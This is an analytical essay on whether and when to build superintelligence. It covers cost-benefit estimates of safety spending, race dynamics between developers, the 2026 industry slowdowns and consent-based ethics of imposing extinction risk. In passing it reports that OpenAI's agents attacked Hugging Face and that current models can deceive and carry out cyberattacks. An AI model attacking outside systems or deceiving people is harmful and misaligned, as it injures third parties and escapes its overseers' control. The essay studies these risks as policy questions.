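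A more serious problem is that Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development. Lashkari noted that most of the leading proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI is built. Holding a system back for six months of testing may cost little money but postpones all of its benefits, so the delay may matter more than the spending. Lashkari also asked whether people should prepare for the worst case when they don't know the probabilities. That would support spending more if they don't know how large the risk is, but spending nothing if they don't know whether spending works, because the worst case is then that it does nothing.

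Shulman and Thornley start with a package of measures that a government could fund against nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. It includes vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

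An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine, so the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits come ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefits are still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

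The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible worlds that fit what we know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they have no data to support that judgment. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. By the same method, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

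Shulman and Thornley's figure for AI is about $1 billion a year, while 1% of American GDP is about $280 billion. Jones calculates what people should spend if large sums keep reducing risk at a given rate, whereas Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of specific projects. A government that accepted both arguments might run out of good projects long before it had spent Jones's amount.

Spending on safety is hard to total because safety and development often share engineers and computers. The public sums that Shulman and Thornley mention are small, such as $20 million in safety grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. Discussing Jones's paper, Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's lower figure would have meant spending about as much on safety as on AI itself.

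### Rare disasters and average losses

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when extreme disasters are not rare enough. Very high warming is unlikely, but its probability may fall only slowly as the warming gets worse, which statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman also assumed that losses grow without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Under these two assumptions the expected loss is infinite, which implies that people should give up almost anything now for a little protection later.

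A hypothetical series of AI accidents illustrates a fat tail. Each accident is ten times as deadly as the one before but only a fifth as likely.

| Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 0.04% | 40,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.008% | 80,000 |

The least likely accident accounts for more than half of the expected deaths. If the table went on forever, the total would have no limit.

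William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions, and that the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against tiny risks, such as a large asteroid strike. He also argued that people can learn how bad warming will be and change course. Robert Pindyck showed that once there is a ceiling on losses, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman did not recommend infinite spending. He thought some ceiling was necessary, but he also thought the right amount to spend would depend heavily on where economists put it.

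Counting only people alive today, extinction would cause at most about 8 billion deaths, so Weitzman's argument doesn't make the expected loss in the worked example infinite. It does show why planning only for the most likely outcome would be a mistake. The launch will most likely go well, and anyone who considered only that outcome would spend nothing on safety. Nordhaus's point about changing course is weaker here than for climate change, because the catastrophe comes all at once.

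### If we don't build it, someone else will

A developer could agree that safety is worth a great deal and still think its own restraint is pointless. If rivals will build superintelligence anyway, the argument goes, humanity faces the risk whatever this developer does, so the risk should not affect its decision.

This is right about any part of the risk that the developer can't change. If the risk is 5% whether or not it joins the race, the 400 million expected deaths are the same either way and don't affect its choice. But if joining raises the risk to 5.2%, for example by making its rivals hurry, that adds 0.2% × 8 billion = 16 million expected deaths, which count against joining.

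If rivals would build superintelligence anyway, they would also deliver most of its benefits, such as cures, so this developer can take credit only for making those benefits better or earlier. Suppose the developer brings success forward by three months, and superintelligence would immediately prevent all 62 million deaths that now occur each year. The earlier arrival would save about 15 million people, slightly fewer than the 16 million expected deaths the developer adds.

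A careful developer could instead lower the risk. Amodei founded Anthropic partly in the hope of doing so, through a strategy he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can copy Anthropic's safety methods, and may have to adopt its practices to compete for staff. He tells recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He admits that being ahead makes the strategy work better but speeds up the whole field.

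Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. He says it could set a good example from second place, and he thinks even its best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. Whether Anthropic has raised or lowered the risk depends on what its rivals would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

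Even developers who all want to survive can make one another worse off. Suppose ten companies can each skip some safety work, and each one that does adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk that AI kills everyone. Skipping the work gives a company an advantage over those that don't, and its owners think this is worth an extra 1 in 500 chance of dying. Each company then prefers to skip the work whatever the others do. But if all ten skip it, none gains an advantage and everyone faces an extra 1 in 50 chance of dying, which adds 160 million expected deaths worldwide.

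Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company is right that its rivals will not wait, but only because the rivals reason the same way. A binding rule that made all ten do the safety work would leave them all better off. Jones thinks the companies' choices almost certainly produce this kind of waste, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

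Competition also favours the developer least worried about the risk. Suppose the true risk is 5%, a launch is worthwhile only below 2%, and five developers estimate the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Their average estimate is correct and four of the five would hold back, but the one with the lowest estimate launches. Shulman and Thornley call this the winner's curse. A developer that finds itself ahead of more cautious rivals therefore has reason to recheck its estimate.

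### Did anyone slow down in 2026?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy applies the argument from inevitability, since a pause that only lets a rival catch up may not make anyone safer.

Pressure to slow down grew over the summer. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the slowdown to the yellow flag in motor racing, which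 forbids overtaking, but noted that the companies had not formally agreed to it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower progress in AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models can show researchers what goes wrong, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

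His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Anthropic committed only to the first step, which *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) describes as letting others watch rather than slowing down. The second step would need an exemption from American competition law, which normally bars rivals from agreeing on how fast to improve their products.

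In November, Anthropic slowed down on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

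Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing new products, and its share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the shares that day for other reasons. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

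If six weeks' delay postponed superintelligence itself, about 7 million people would die in the meantime. Even if superintelligence could have saved all of them, lowering the worked example's risk from 5% to about 4.9% would make the delay worthwhile for people alive today. If rivals launched on schedule, far fewer people would die because of the delay, but it would also do less good, because safety work on Anthropic's model would not make a rival's model safe.

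These cases refute the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible, but they are weaker evidence that companies can slow down for long enough to matter. Amodei wants rules that bind everyone. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he proposes Congress require audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each new threshold.

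The US government has preferred voluntary measures. In September, the leading companies signed an accord at the White House agreeing to police themselves, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan notes, there were still no new laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and their smaller competitors can't. This is a good reason to exempt small, harmless models from expensive audits, but not the few companies that can build the most powerful models.

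China poses the hardest problem for anyone who hopes to slow AI development. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he estimates American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China called the September proposals a "Cold War tactic". Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports bills to tighten controls on advanced chips.

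Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that a lead of this size is much too short. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. In his view, development should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

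Much of this disagreement is about how quickly safety research reduces risk. Suppose the aim is to cut the worked example's risk from 5% to 0.5%. If each year of research halves the risk, this takes a little over three years. If each year cuts the risk by only a tenth, it takes about 22 years. In that slower case, using a 12-month lead for safety research would lower the risk only to 4.5%, but that would still prevent 40 million expected deaths, provided the safer system is the one launched.

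## May some people impose the risk on everyone?

Launching superintelligence differs from choosing to have a dangerous operation because it risks everyone's life, not just the chooser's. *Risk Ethics* points out that maximising expected value makes no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself for some benefit and imposing it on someone else. Medical ethics depends on that distinction. A surgeon may not perform an operation that a patient refuses, even if he is right that it would add ten years to her life. Doctors do operate without consent on unconscious patients who would otherwise die, but that exception doesn't cover a developer, because most people are able to give or refuse consent.

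Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery therefore helps with whether the operation is a good bet, but not with who may order it.

### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much danger people accept in return for a benefit. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its yearly benefit per person. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria*, he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones. If that ratio were a moral rule, someone willing to take a 5% risk herself could impose only a 0.005% risk on others.

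Starr assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. But people may put up with a hazard because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Skiers also enjoy skiing more than most people would, so they might accept more danger than the public does even if choosing a risk didn't make it more acceptable. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Facts and Fears* (1980), suspected that people dislike involuntary risks partly because such risks are often unfair or could kill many people at once. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" level of risk.

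These criticisms undermine the figure of 1,000, but they don't help the developer much. A launch would be involuntary for nearly everyone. It could also kill everyone at once, so people couldn't rely on trial and error to find the right balance.

### A right not to be put at risk

A strict right not to be endangered would forbid driving, since any driver might hit a pedestrian. Anyone who believes in such a right therefore has to say when people may override it. Steigleder complains in *Risk and Rights* that philosophers have done little more than sketch an answer.

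Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override it only if the exposure belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because drivers endanger one another but can all travel more easily than if nobody drove.

The launch in the worked example exposes everyone to the same danger, but that isn't enough to make it equitable, because a few companies would impose the risk and other people have no comparable freedom to endanger them in return. Hansson's criterion also requires that each person gain. If success brought long lives only to people who could afford them, everyone else would face a 5% chance of death with no benefit, and the criterion would forbid the launch however much the rich gained. An expert quoted in MIT's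 *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* worried that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

A developer could reply that superintelligence is part of a much larger system, technological progress, which has benefited nearly everyone. The reply has some force, but if a "system" can be that large, almost any single danger could be justified in the same way. It seems more reasonable to require that a programme able to end the whole system be justifiable on its own.

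### Prospects beforehand and complaints afterwards

Contractualists hold that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In the best-known version, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon judges whether a rejection is reasonable by comparing people's complaints one at a time, without adding them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death. Contractualists disagree about what counts as a complaint when an act only risks harm.

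Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the disagreement with a case from Johann Frick's 2015 paper on social risk. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. A safe vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. A risky vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick judges a policy by each person's prospects (*ex ante*) and chooses the risky vaccine because it is the better bet for every child. If we instead judge a policy by how people actually fare (*ex post*), the risky vaccine is harder to justify, because about 1,000 children would die and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

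If people's prospects are what matters, everyone might have reason to accept the launch. If success gave each person 20 extra years, taking the 5% risk would raise the life expectancy of anyone with less than 380 years left, and so of everyone. But people haven't agreed to a bet just because it is in their interest, and they may care about things other than their own lifespan.

Scanlon originally judged a principle by how people end up faring under it. If some people would fare terribly, and nobody would fare nearly as badly under an alternative, he thought the losers had a reasonable complaint even if the gamble had been a good one for everybody. In the worked example, the losers would be all 8 billion people, and their 95% chance of living would not answer their complaint.

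Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects that contractualists who judge by outcomes would have to forbid nearly everything useful, since someone who knew that she would die because of a new bridge would reject the bridge. She thinks that contractualists who judge by prospects would be adding up harms and benefits after all, because when risks are spread evenly, whatever is best for each person is roughly what produces the largest total. Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position and credits Frick's work.

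The launch is in one way easier to defend than the risky vaccine. The children who die from the vaccine are killed by a policy that benefits the others, but if superintelligence kills everyone, nobody benefits from anyone else's death. But Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On that view, people would have some complaint even if the launch went well, because they would have spent ten years under a threat they had not chosen.

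When people's prospects differ, judging by prospects can also favor saving fewer lives on average. Frick imagines that a miner called Jones will die underground unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has a complaint as strong as his.

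Now suppose that waiting a year would cut the risk of the launch from 5% to 4%, and that one patient will certainly die during that year unless superintelligence cures her. Waiting would take away her 95% chance of survival and raise everyone else's chance by one percentage point. If we compare complaints one at a time, hers is by far the strongest, so we should launch at once, even though waiting would prevent 80 million expected deaths. Frick recognizes this problem. He thinks we should let Jones die if saving him would mean 20 expected deaths among 1,000 other miners. He allows concern for people's overall well-being to override the comparison of complaints, which makes the number of people at risk relevant again.

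### Who gains from haste?

Even if everyone gained from the launch, they would not all want it at the same time. Suppose again that a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%. The table shows each person's chance of being alive just after a successful launch, based on rough death rates for a rich country.

| Age at the planned launch date | Chance of dying of other causes within ten years | Chance of living to see success: no delay | With the delay |
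|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 95% | 96.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 95% | 92.6% |
| 80 | 60% | 95% | 39% |

Anyone with more than about a 2.6% chance of dying of other causes during the delay is more likely to survive without it. That includes most old people and many sick people of any age. The 20-year-old is slightly better off waiting, but the 80-year-old would probably die during the delay.

Poverty has a similar effect, because people with a poor quality of life have less to lose and more to gain, provided they share in the benefits. They also tend to die sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries at more than 25 years. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life but does not close it.

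Bostrom therefore thinks that giving priority to the worst off, which philosophers call prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch. He rejects the opposing view that a life is complete after about 70 years, which would mean that old people have little left to gain and children have most to lose from a failed launch. He argues that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, when researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health, more than two-thirds said a month at most.

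His argument against the full cup is convincing, but the case for speed also depends on his identifying the worst off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If the launch failed, small children would have the shortest lives. About 2 billion people are under 15, so a 5% risk means about 100 million expected deaths in that age group. Someone who gives priority to those who have had the least life should give these deaths extra weight too.

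### The people who die while others wait

The strongest reply to an objection based on consent is that delaying superintelligence can also harm people who never agreed to wait. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could have saved them, those who held it back made a decision about their lives without asking them. Requiring everyone's consent would then forbid both launching superintelligence and delaying it.

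This shows that unanimous consent can't be the rule, but it doesn't show that the two decisions are alike. We normally need people's permission to endanger them, but not to refrain. If refraining needed permission too, one dying patient could demand that everyone else risk death for her sake. During a delay, the patient dies of a disease, whereas in a failed launch the developer's own system kills people who might otherwise have lived for decades.

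The distinction is less clear when a government stops a developer who is ready to launch, because the government is preventing someone else from helping patients, not just failing to help them itself. Still, a government may stop a chemist from making a medicine by a method that could blow up the town, even if some patients will die without the medicine. It then has a strong duty to look for a safer method.

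Some people reject any moral distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them. *Risk Within Reason* criticizes society for putting too much weight on "risks of commission rather than omission" when managing danger. Suppose instead that causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one. The benefits needed to justify the 5% risk then rise from about 421 million lives to 4.2 billion. By the earlier calculation, twenty extra years for everyone were worth 4 billion lives, which would fall just short. But 1,400-year lives were worth 272 billion, which would justify the launch even if causing a death were 600 times as bad.

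The distinction has a clearer effect on timing. If all deaths count equally, a year's delay must lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough.

### How much risk would people accept?

Few surveys have asked people what risk they would accept in return for stated benefits. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports one such survey, which Noetel helped to run, of 933 Australians. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

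These answers are much more cautious than a count of lives would be. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% would prevent 360 million expected deaths, while about 620 million people would die of other causes in ten years. The Australians may doubt that AI would save many of those people, or think extinction far worse than the same number of separate deaths. They may also object to someone else taking the risk for them. We can't tell from the figures which of these reasons they had, and people who have never thought about this trade may answer differently after discussing it. Noetel himself argues for stronger regulation of AI.

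The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, paid for a larger American poll of 2,000 adults, interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), says that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only after such proof. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

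The institute's press release describes all 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, but nearly half of them wanted a permanent ban. Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who were unsure and people who were content with development through normal business processes. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette's own report, counts 16% of adults as supporters of developing superhuman AI under current conditions.

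The questions may also have made caution an easy choice. Waiting for proof of safety sounds sensible to almost anyone, and the pollsters did not specify how long the proof might take or how small a risk would count as safe. Some respondents also seem to have agreed with whatever they read. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation had the most support in that group. Still, the pollsters had described the possible benefits before asking for an overall view, and 58% of respondents called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI. Many of them evidently saw the appeal of building it but still wanted to wait.

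Bryson Gillette found that opponents of developing superhuman AI under current conditions tended to be older, and that 39% of supporters were under 35. If people judged only by their own odds of survival, older adults would be the most eager to develop AI quickly. But older people may put their grandchildren's future first. They may also think AI is more dangerous, or doubt that its cures would arrive in time for them.

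### What a legitimate decision would need

Nobody could get the consent of all 8 billion people, and requiring it would let any one person decide for everyone else by refusing. Democracies handle smaller imposed risks, such as those from power stations, by letting elected governments set limits and change them. A company that launched superintelligence because its own directors judged the risk acceptable would have no such authority. When Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, they most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators, with AI companies in fourth place.

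In 2025 the institute called for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are necessary because scientists can estimate the risk but have no special authority to decide how much of it other people must bear, and voters can't measure the risk themselves. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* adds that for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. People who don't profit from the launch would therefore have to test the system, and someone would need the power to stop the launch if the system failed the tests.

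A fair decision would also settle, before the launch, who gets the benefits. Those responsible for an ordinary accident can compensate the victims afterwards, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticises Frick's approach because it can't explain why they should. Nobody could compensate anyone after extinction, so before the launch people would need a binding promise of whatever they are owed for bearing the risk, such as guaranteed access to new treatments.

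One country's voters could not authorise the launch for the rest of the world. Americans and Australians together make up less than 5% of the people who would bear the risk, and similar polls elsewhere might give different answers. An agreement among many governments would come closer to authorising it, but some of those governments don't represent their people. Children also can't vote in any country, though they have the most years to lose.

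The same standards apply to a decision to wait. Bostrom fears that a short pause could become a permanent ban, or that enforcing it could require powerful surveillance. A pause would be easier to justify to someone who is dying if it had an end date, if extending it required a new vote, and if governments used the time to make the AI safer and to look for other ways to treat her.
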